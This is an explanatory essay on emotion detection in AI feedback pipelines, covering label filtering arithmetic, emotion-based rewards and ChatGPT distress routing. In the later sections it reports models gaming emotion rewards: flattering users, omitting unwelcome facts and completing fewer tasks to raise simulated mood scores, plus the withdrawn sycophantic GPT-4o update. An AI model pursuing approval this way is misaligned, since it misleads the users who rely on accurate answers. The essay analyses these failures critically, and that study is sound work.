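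*Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures from real telephone calls between eye patients and an automated clinical agent. It compares models given audio of the patient's voice with models given a transcript. On one-word answers such as "No", each of five models given the transcript caught only three or four of the 39 answers that annotators had heard as frustrated. The most sensitive model given audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 23 of the 39 but also flagged 77 of the 278 other answers, so 23% of its flags were correct.

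Even that 23% makes the model look too accurate, because Michael and colleagues combined two samples. In six calls, they had balanced the frustrated and calm turns, and 21 of the 47 one-word answers were frustrated. There, 13 of the model's 23 alarms were correct (57%). In the other 24 calls, they kept every turn they could label, and 18 of the 270 one-word answers were frustrated. There, only 10 of the model's 77 alarms were correct (13%). The false-alarm rate was lower in those 24 calls (27% compared with 38%), but a much larger share of the alarms were wrong because so few of the answers were frustrated.

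The sensitivity also depended on the model and on a sentence in the prompt. Those 23 correct alarms came after Michael and colleagues told the model to attend to how the patient spoke. When they gave the audio and transcript models identical instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 4 of the 39. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from the same family, caught 4 even when told to attend to how the patient spoke. A developer who changes the prompt or updates the model has to measure the detector's error rates again.

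### Filtering 100,000 labels

A developer who wants to delete bad labels needs to know how often the detector flags labels that a rater's emotional state has distorted, and how often it flags undistorted ones. If a frustrated rater gives an undistorted label, flagging it is a false alarm, even though the detector is right about her frustration.

Suppose the developer has 100,000 labels on pairs of answers in which one answer is better and the other cites an invented court case. Without distortion, raters choose the better answer 70% of the time. In 10% of the labels, the rater's state has lowered that chance by 0.15, the same shift as in the illustration of the rater-state model. This lowers the better answer's overall share from 70% to 68.5%, an error of 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. The detector flags 60% of the distorted labels and 15% of the undistorted ones, and the developer deletes every flagged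 label.

| | All labels | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest | 90,000 | 13,500 | 76,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 19,500 | 80,500 |

Only 6,000 of the 19,500 deleted labels, or 31%, were distorted, but the filter may still be worth using if the developer has plenty of labels to spare. If the honest labels it deletes are just like those it keeps, the developer loses some data and the error falls by half, to 4,000 × 0.15 / 80,500, or about 0.0075.

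The deleted honest labels probably differ from the ones that are kept, because the detector flags people partly for noticing a mistake. A rater who looks up the court case finds that it doesn't exist, gets annoyed and picks the other answer, while a rater who doesn't look it up stays calm and sometimes picks the answer with the invented case because it sounds authoritative.

Suppose the honest labels it flags favour the better answer by 0.10 more than the honest labels it doesn't. To average 70%, the flagged ones must favour it 78.5% of the time and the others 68.5%. Deleting the flagged labels leaves 76,500 honest labels that fall short of 70% by 0.015, and 4,000 distorted ones that fall short by 0.15. The error is now

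(76,500 × 0.015 + 4,000 × 0.15) / 80,500 ≈ 0.022.

The developer has removed most of the distorted labels but made the data slightly worse, with the better answer's share falling from 68.5% to 67.8%. It has also discarded 19,500 labels that it paid for.

Let d be the size of the distortion and g the gap between the honest labels that the detector flags and those it doesn't. Setting the error after filtering equal to the error before gives the gap at which the filter makes no difference:

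g = bd(s − a) / [a(1 − a)].

Here it is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.45 / (0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.053. With a smaller gap the filter helps, and with a larger one it does harm. The result changes a lot with the other assumptions:

| Labels distorted | Sensitivity | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 15% | 31% | 0.053 |
| 1% | 60% | 15% | 4% | 0.005 |
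| 30% | 60% | 15% | 63% | 0.159 |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 57% | 0.174 |
| 10% | 100% | 15% | 43% | 0.100 |

When distortion is rare, the filter does harm at almost any gap. If the true share of distorted labels were close to the 0.8% of complaints that the Qwen model labeled unfair, a filter with these error rates would be very hard to justify. Reducing false alarms helps much more than raising sensitivity. Cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 5% more than triples the largest gap at which the filter does no harm.

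The last row could describe a perfect anger detector. Suppose every distorted label comes from an angry rater, and 15% of the honest labels do too. The detector flags exactly the angry raters, so filtering deletes all the distorted labels and 13,500 honest ones, 23,500 in total. With a gap of 0.10, the error is 0.015 both before and after filtering. A better camera or model wouldn't reduce it, because the detector already identifies every angry rater correctly.

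None of these inputs comes from a study of raters. The gap might be zero or even negative, since angry people can be careless, and then the filter would do better than the first calculation suggests. The distortion might also be larger than 0.15, or it might have no common direction, in which case the filter would have little to correct.

The developer can tell whether the filter helps without knowing which labels are distorted. The filter raises the better answer's share only if the flagged labels, as a group, favour that answer less often than the unflagged ones do. In the example, the flagged labels favour it 71.3% of the time, even with 6,000 distorted labels among them, and the unflagged ones 67.8%, so the filter lowers its share. The developer can estimate both percentages from comparisons where the better answer is already known.

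The calculation also treats all raters alike, so it leaves out the effect of unequal false-alarm rates between groups.

### What partial weights change

A cautious developer might keep the flagged labels at half weight. With a weight of w on each flagged label and 1 on the others, the error in the example becomes

[0.15 × (4,000 + 6,000w) + 11,475g(1 − w)] / (80,500 + 19,500w).

The first term is the distortion that remains, and the second comes from undercounting honest labels that were better than average. The table gives the error in percentage points:

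| Gap between honest labels, g | w = 0 (delete) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 (no change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.46 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.17 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.85 | 1.50 |

Along each row the error moves steadily in one direction, so a partial weight is never better than both extremes. A developer who doesn't know the gap can use a partial weight to avoid part of the possible loss, but gives up part of the possible gain. With a gap of 0.10, counting the flagged labels double would cut the error to about 1.0 points, though few developers who use an anger detector intend to give angry raters more weight.

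Weighting can improve on both extremes if the weights vary with the score. Suppose 5,000 of the 19,500 flagged labels have very high anger scores, and only 60% of those favour the better answer, compared with about 75% of the other 14,500. Deleting only the 5,000 reduces the error from 1.5 points to about 1.05. To find that group, the developer must check how accurate the labels are at each level of the score.

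Some systems adjust feedback for reasons unrelated to emotion. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* reduces the reward when a message has little similarity to the previous exchange, because the message may not be a reaction to the last answer. *WildReward* (2026) treats complaints about correct refusals as noise, since users often object when a chatbot rightly declines a request. Both rules depend on what the feedback is about, so a furious message about a real mistake keeps its full value. They can still fail, for example if the software misclassifies an unnecessary refusal as correct.

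A filter also acts on feedback that is already a skewed sample. Wang and colleagues point out that some answers are much more likely than others to make a user react at all. A common correction is to give underrepresented kinds of feedback more weight. But if the developer deletes every mark with a high anger score, none are left to weight. Keeping even a random tenth of them, at ten times the weight, would avoid that problem but make the estimates noisier.

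### What happened when Qwen changed the weights

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a coding model to imitate the assistant's side of the engineers' conversations, weighting the loss by the users' reactions. The team gave neutral text a weight of 1, varied the weight on rejected text, and measured the share of software problems the model solved, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Weight on text that users rejected | Problems solved |
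|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | 41.8% |

Deleting the rejected text or halving its weight made the model worse, but reducing its weight slightly made the model better. The Qwen Team concludes that rejected text still contains useful material, which is plausible, since an answer with one bug may be mostly sound code. Discarding whole conversations that had failed or that the user had abandoned didn't significantly improve the model.

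This experiment tests something close to the opposite of an emotion filter, so its results shouldn't be read as evidence against such filters. A weight of 0 removes the answer that a user complained about, whereas an emotion filter removes the complaint. Here, that would mean treating the rejected answer as neutral and raising its weight from 0.8 back to 1. The labels also record approval rather than emotion, and the engineers were users rather than hired raters. The experiment is still relevant to emotion filters because it shows that discarding data can do more harm than expected, and that the best weight was hard to guess in advance. There is no obvious reason why 0.5 should be worse than 0, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On one of the benchmarks, the best version of weighting beat the best version of ordinary training by only one percentage point.

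The Qwen Team got better results by training the model to avoid rejected text. Its method adapts KTO, an algorithm that learns from single approvals and rejections instead of pairs. For each stretch of rejected text, the loss is

−λσ(−β(r − z)).

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives that text and the probability given by the frozen model it started from, z is a running average of r, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between r and z. Training reduces the loss by making rejected text less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, this model solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

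The number λ sets how much a rejection counts, so it is a closer analogue of the weight a developer might put on angry feedback. The Qwen Team tried values of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, which gave average scores of 40.5%, 41.3% and 42.2%, and the order was the same on all three benchmarks. Giving complaints less weight therefore made the model slightly worse. But λ changed the weight of every complaint equally, so these results don't directly show the effect of giving less weight to only the angry or unfair ones. The Qwen Team could have tested this with the labels. It suggests that developers could down-weight or filter the unfair complaints, but it reports no results from doing so.

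### Mixed results from ordinary users

The engineers were skilled, and their requests had fairly clear outcomes. Liu and colleagues looked at messier feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly there to test and compare chatbots, while WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

Finding the feedback was already difficult. Two researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained any (0.70, corrected for chance). A prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, found 35.9% of the feedback in fully labelled conversations, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback (its precision). More than half of the later messages in these conversations were feedback, so flagging every later message would have found all the feedback with a precision above 50%. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback,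 the same model had a precision of 100%, because there was almost nothing to flag wrongly. The model was small and is now old, but a developer who saw only the test on excerpts would have badly overrated it.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One was KTO, using only whether each reaction was positive or negative. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate. It answered either random requests or requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, and in one version it could see the complaint. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

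| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Positive or negative reaction only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint visible | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

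Using only the direction of the reaction helped Mistral a good deal, but it barely changed Vicuna's score on the short questions and lowered it on the hard ones. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions, but much worse scores on the hard ones than ignoring the complaint did. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may stop following instructions. Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, without using any feedback, worked best on the hard questions.

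Some user feedback is too noisy to keep, but there is little sign that anger is the reason. Refusals are one likely source of undeserved complaints, and Liu and colleagues found that they made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers, whether users had reacted well, badly or not at all. They found a clearer problem with praise. Requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also the most poorly written. Many came from users who praise a chatbot for breaking its rules, and an anger filter would keep all of that praise.

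## Using detected emotion as the reward

Filtering or weighting ratings by detected emotion changes how much each rating counts, but the chatbot still learns from the ratings. A developer can instead drop the ratings and train the chatbot to elicit reactions that the detector scores as good. The chatbot can then learn to exploit detector mistakes that, in a filter, would have removed or kept the wrong data.

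### Training a game character with faces

Much of the early work used games and robots. In TAMER, a training method devised by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a person watches a program act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program learns to predict this feedback and picks the action with the best predicted feedback. People press the keys often at first and then much less, so *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) examined whether facial expressions could provide the feedback instead.

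Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum and kept the data from 498. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train a character in a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would help to train it, although only key presses had any effect. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard of the relatives or friends training beside them.

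Afterwards the researchers trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video around each press, whether the press was positive or negative. They tested it on visitors whose videos it hadn't been trained on, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, and 78% for those with both.

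Li and colleagues then simulated the training again with these predictions in place of the key presses. In three of the four groups, Mario learned only a little better than from random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, he scored around 10, compared with around 20 when every prediction was correct.

The net signal is 75% stronger at 78% accuracy than at 66%. At 66%, 34 of every 100 predictions have the wrong sign and cancel 34 of the right ones, which leaves a net signal of 32. At 78%, the net signal is 56. But the visitors in the 78% group also had the most reason to exaggerate their expressions, and the network only received video from moments when someone had pressed a key, so it never had to distinguish a reaction to Mario from a reaction to something else, such as a brother's remark.

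### Fixed emotions and learned mappings

DQN-TAMER (Arakawa et al., 2018) used an existing classifier to label the emotion on a trainer's face and a predefined rule to turn that label into feedback. This works only if the label is correct and the rule assigns it the right value. If a player laughs in exasperation as Mario walks into a pit, a rule that counts happiness as approval could reward the fall.

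Li and colleagues' network learned which facial movements accompanied approval, using the visitors' own key presses as labels, without naming emotions. It could therefore in principle learn that exasperated laughs go with disapproval. A learned mapping like this depends much less on emotion theory, because it can work whether or not a laugh expresses happiness, as long as similar laughs go with similar verdicts often enough.

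Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, learned such a mapping without asking anyone to teach. They had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. They paid the viewers in proportion to the taxi's score, so the viewers would care what it did, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A neural network then learned to predict the points from facial movements and head motion.

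The network had to rank the three kinds of object by value from a person's reactions alone, and it did better than chance. Six of the researchers tried a similar task, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.21 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give. Only one of the six clearly beat chance.

In a live trial with ten new people, the taxi adjusted its behaviour to their reactions and earned more than a randomly driven one in nine of the ten cases. The network also transferred to a robot sorting cans for recycling. When Cui and colleagues averaged its scores over the people watching, its ranking of eight robot performances correlated at 0.70 with the true ranking. Averaging probably helped, as it did in Cowen and colleagues' study of reactions to videos.

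A chatbot developer would have trouble copying this design. Training the mapping requires knowing the true value of each event, and nobody knows that for most chatbot answers. The developer could train it on answers that software can check, but a mapping learned from facial reactions to failed calculations may not work for reactions to a tactless letter. The watchers also earned more when the taxi did well, which gave them a financial reason to react that a rater paid by the hour doesn't have.

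Natasha Jaques and colleagues worked on a task where the reaction itself was closer to the goal. In 2018 they trained a sketching program to produce drawings that it predicted would get more positive facial expressions, and new viewers rated the results more highly. They later trained chatbots on signals that included the sentiment of people's replies. A smile is a reasonable measure of success for a sketch, but a chatbot's reply may also have to be true.

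### When nobody shows that something went wrong

A system can learn from people's reactions only if people react. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do with 40 people, who each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The researchers scripted the robot to interrupt, make irrelevant comments, and give too much or too little information. After each exchange, the participant pressed a button to record whether the robot had made a mistake, so the labels came from participants instead of outside observers.

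People reported a mistake in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges. None of the models the researchers trained on the videos could detect these mistakes. The best had an AUC of 0.48. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random exchange with a mistake higher than a random one without, so 0.5 is chance. The same method reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused, which suggests that it could recognise confusion when people displayed it.

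Human observers did little better. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and were right 56% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. The best observer scored 70%, the same as always answering "no mistake" would have scored, since 14 of the 20 clips contained no mistake.

The observers couldn't hear the conversation, and the words might have revealed many of the mistakes. Janssens and colleagues also point out that the mistakes had no consequences for participants, that the robot never responded to their reactions, and that having a button may have reduced their need to show displeasure. These limits make the result less general, but a paid rater, who also has a button for bad answers, is in much the same position.

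### A simulated user with a mood score

Recent work avoids reading faces by simulating the user. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to comfort simulated users. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, plays each user from a script containing a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as to receive sincere praise. After each of Qwen's replies, DeepSeek-V3 infers how the user would feel, updates a mood score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

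Training raised the model's average score on 100 new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The share of mathematics test problems it solved fell only slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%.

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The term "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer against a known solution. Wang and colleagues apply the term to emotion because their simulator follows set steps to derive each change in the simulated user's mood from the user's script and the conversation. Researchers can therefore trace how a score arose and, with fixed settings, reproduce it. But because the user is simulated, there are no real feelings to check the score against. *Evolving Support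 Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because it has no single correct answer.

The main evidence for the mood score comes from the simulator's developers. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the score and a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships in counselling. However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of a client, using the thoughts it had written for the simulated user, so the correlation mostly shows that the model is consistent.

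Zhang and colleagues also asked four people to read 100 excerpts and judge whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, the readers agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that readers find the simulated moods plausible. In the terms used for emotion detectors, these figures measure agreement about the perceived emotion of a fictional user.

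The score also depends on how the researchers write the simulated users. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to both train and test the model. When they tested the trained model on simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please, its score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6. That is still a large improvement on the starting score of 13.3, but neither result predicts how real people would feel.

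### Pleasing the user or finishing the task

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used simulated emotion in conversations with a practical goal, such as finding and booking a hotel. At each turn their system, LUSTER, generates several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with one of seven emotions. A fixed rule scores a positive emotion as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for reply i, which the researchers call its emotion advantage, is

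(mᵢ − mean of m) / standard deviation of m,

where mᵢ is the score of the reaction to that reply. If four replies leave the user satisfied, neutral, neutral and dissatisfied, their scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and their rewards are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

Subtracting the mean helps separate the effect of a reply from incidental emotion, such as a bad mood the user was already in. If a user who was already furious about a cancelled flight reacts equally badly to all four replies, the scores are equal and the system discards them. A detector watching one person can't make this separation. But the method needs the same user to react to several replies from the same moment, which only a simulated user can do.

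Feng and colleagues also recorded whether the user's task was completed, to check what happened when the system learned only to please. They trained two language models, Llama and Phi, first by imitation and then with different rewards. Sentiment is the average reaction on the scale from −1 to 1, and errors are details that a reply left out or made up.

| Model and reward | Tasks completed | Sentiment | Errors |
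|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Llama, sentiment | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Llama, task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Llama, both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |
| Phi, imitation only | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Phi, sentiment | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Phi, task success | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Phi, both | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

Rewarding sentiment alone made Llama's simulated users happier, but Llama completed fewer of their tasks. Its completion rate fell by 5.7 points. With 3,000 test conversations for each version, that is too large to be chance variation between conversations, though another training run might have turned out differently. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to get positive reactions even with made-up or incomplete information. Phi completed slightly more tasks after the same training, so the drop isn't inevitable,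 but Phi also made more errors. Both models completed the most tasks when the reward combined sentiment with task success. Anyone using emotion as a reward should probably pair it with a measure of task success.

### Newer versions of the method

Researchers continued refining simulated emotion in 2026, mostly by making training more efficient. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train the model more on the kinds of simulated user that it satisfies about half the time. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 53.9 to 79.2, compared with 72.0 when it trained equally on all kinds. They kept the simulator fixed because one that changed during training might become too easy to please, but any fault the fixed simulator already has stays in the reward. They also used other AI models for some of their tests,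 which is better than testing only with the simulator that gave the rewards.

Two other methods reward individual replies. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. *MICA* (2026) represents the user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, where zero means no unmet needs, and rewards a reply for moving the point closer to zero. If the point moves from (3, 0, 4) to (3, 0, 0), its distance from zero falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2.

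This shows more precisely which reply helped, but it can penalise a reply that upsets the user now and helps later, such as telling someone that the friend she is angry with has a point. *MICA* combines its immediate reward with a longer-term one to avoid this. The longer-term reward only helps if the benefit appears before the conversation ends, and in this example the friend may not apologise until a week later.

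### Flattery as a way to score well

A weak emotion detector is in one respect more useful as a reward than as a filter, because its random errors largely cancel out over thousands of conversations. But errors that always favour the same kind of reply don't cancel out, and training makes that kind of reply more common.

Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into a café. An honest reply about the rent leaves her with a mood score of 60 and an enthusiastic one leaves her with 70, so the rewards are 0.60 and 0.70. If training uses the same penalty for moving away from the starting model as the earlier preference-label calculation, it multiplies the odds of the enthusiastic reply by exp(0.10/λ). If the two replies were equally likely at first, the enthusiastic one ends up with a probability of 73% when λ is 0.1 and over 99% when λ is 0.02. This can happen even if the detector measures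 her mood perfectly, because the reward doesn't account for what happens to her savings.

Besides flattering the user, a chatbot could raise the score by soothing someone who ought to be worried, or by leaving out the unwelcome part of an answer. This can happen without any intention to manipulate, because training favours replies that scored well for whatever reason. Cui and colleagues also warn of deliberate misuse, such as recording people's reactions to political messages to make the messages more persuasive.

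RLVER's results give some reason for concern, because praise became much more frequent during training while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Of the 500 simulated users in the training set, 57 wanted praise for what they had done and 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault. For the second group, about one user in eight, the reward favours agreement over an accurate account of the quarrel, because it doesn't check whether they were at fault. The standard simulated users also sometimes responded well to general encouragement that didn't address what they wanted.

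Praise can be deserved, and the same set included 66 users who wanted a critical analysis of what had gone wrong and 66 who wanted help reflecting on their own part in it. Flattering these users should have lowered the score. Wang and colleagues tested one possible shortcut, longer replies, and found that length didn't explain the gains, but this doesn't show how much of the praise was deserved.

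The same doubt applies to the rankings of commercial models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8 and the March 2025 version scored 79.9, the highest of 18 models. The newer version may have scored higher because it was a much better listener or because it agreed with people more readily, and a mood score can't distinguish the two.

A month after that version, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it because the model had become too flattering. The company later concluded that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the changes were made at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

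It is also evidence about approval, not about emotion detectors. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, so no software had to guess what the user felt. But a detector wouldn't obviously be safer. A user can smile at a compliment, then press thumbs-down because it didn't answer her question. A reward based on her smile would count the compliment as a success.

### When comfort is the task

Sometimes how the user feels is most of what matters. Someone whose dog has died may want company, and an accurate explanation of kidney failure could still be a bad reply. Asking her whether she feels better then measures success directly. Judging replies by their content could be worse, because the same sentence may comfort one person and irritate another. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* cites psychological research finding that support works best when it matches what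 the person currently needs, which may be reassurance at first and advice later.

RLVER seems to have taught the model when advice was welcome, at least to the users DeepSeek-V3 simulated. At the start of training, advice lowered these users' mood by about 4 points on average. By the end, the best version of the model still rarely gave advice, but the users' mood tended to rise when it did. A fixed rule such as "show empathy before giving advice" might not have achieved as much.

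The defence is good for conversations where the user wants comfort and nothing important depends on the facts. It is weaker when she wants comfort about a decision she still has to make. A widow who asks whether she missed the signs of her husband's illness may need a gentle answer, but if her son now has the same symptoms, she also needs to hear that he should see a doctor. Her mood at the end of the conversation would be a poor measure of that answer. A developer could ask her a week later whether the conversation had helped. This would be slower and more expensive than using a simulated score, but the judgment would at least be her own.

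## Detecting distress to route or review conversations

A user who tells a chatbot that she can't see a reason to go on may need more help than the chatbot can give. Some companies run software that tries to identify users like her, so that a more careful model can answer or a person can step in. A suicidal user may die if the software misses her, whereas a feedback filter that misses an angry rater leaves one doubtful rating in the data. A company can therefore accept far more false alarms from a crisis detector than from a feedback filter, provided that its response to a false alarm does little harm.

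### How ChatGPT responds to signs of distress

Distress detection is probably the most widespread use of state inference in AI oversight, since ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI trains the model to recognise distress and suggest crisis lines, and uses separate classifiers to block answers that break its safety rules. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was, and that the safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It added several more steps over the next nine months.

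ChatGPT has a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that the router would send conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

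Distress detection can also trigger an alert to parents, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes. A parent and a teenager link their accounts. If the software detects that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. The company expects some false alarms but thinks they are better than staying silent.

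Adults got a voluntary version in May 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI explains that a user can name one adult, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Reviewers then decide whether to send a short message, which gives the general reason but no part of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. The feature only helps people who set it up beforehand. NPR reported in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user and at first denied having it. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

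The newest step carries information from one conversation to the next. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else from a user who wrote about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 56%, for example, or from 70% to 97%.

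The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but a few could still be badly wrong. A wrong summary has a longer effect than an ordinary false alarm because it can influence how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common these conversations are and how much ChatGPT's responses improved. OpenAI calls a response undesired if it doesn't fully follow the company's rules for such conversations.

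| | Users per week | Messages | Fall in undesired responses, real use | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

The last two columns have different baselines. OpenAI itself estimated the changes in real use by comparing the updated GPT-5 with the version from August 2025. For the other column, psychiatrists and psychologists working with the company rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable, people rating at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' judgments overlapped more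 than chance would predict but still often differed.

None of these figures gives the detector's accuracy. OpenAI didn't publish the detector's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, though it notes in a footnote that finding a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. The fall in undesired responses doesn't show the detector's accuracy either. OpenAI has to find conversations before it can count the bad responses in real use, so a crisis that its software missed would presumably be missing from the count.

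The prevalence estimates depend on the same unknown error rates. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the 0.15% that OpenAI reports for suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

### Intent, risk and feeling

A distress detector could be designed to identify explicit statements of intent, clinical risk (how likely the person is to harm herself), or felt emotion. These don't always occur together. A user can calmly describe a plan because she has made up her mind. Another can be in agony after a break-up without any thought of suicide, and a third can be in real danger and deny it.

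Explicit statements are the easiest to validate because the evidence is in the text. Two readers with the same definition can check whether a user wrote that she intends to kill herself. They may disagree about a joke, a song lyric or a character in a novel, but they can often resolve the disagreement by reading more of the conversation or improving the definition. The 0.15% figure falls into this category because it counts users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

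To validate a measure of clinical risk, a company would have to know what happened to people afterwards. Deaths are rare and the company seldom learns of them. A successful intervention also makes a correct alarm look like a false one, because the person survives. Researchers therefore use clinicians' judgements, which are useful but fallible. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians read conversations in which a language model played a user with a set level of suicide risk. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level 72% of the time and were too low in nine in ten of the mismatches. Some mismatches may have occurred because the language model played the part badly.

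Chatbots also have trouble with intermediate levels of risk. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes an older test in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each received 30 questions about suicide 100 times. None directly answered any very high-risk question, but they didn't meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels.

Felt emotion is hardest to validate, for all the reasons that apply to anger, and how upset someone sounds is a poor guide to what they intend. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the 25 models it tested gave no answer to 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, but to only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, because a filter blocked its replies. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored those missing replies as good results.

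### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches nine in ten users who state an intent to kill themselves, and a specificity of 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These values are invented. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a million users include 1,500 people with stated intent. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. The share of alarms that are correct, its positive predictive value, is

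1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

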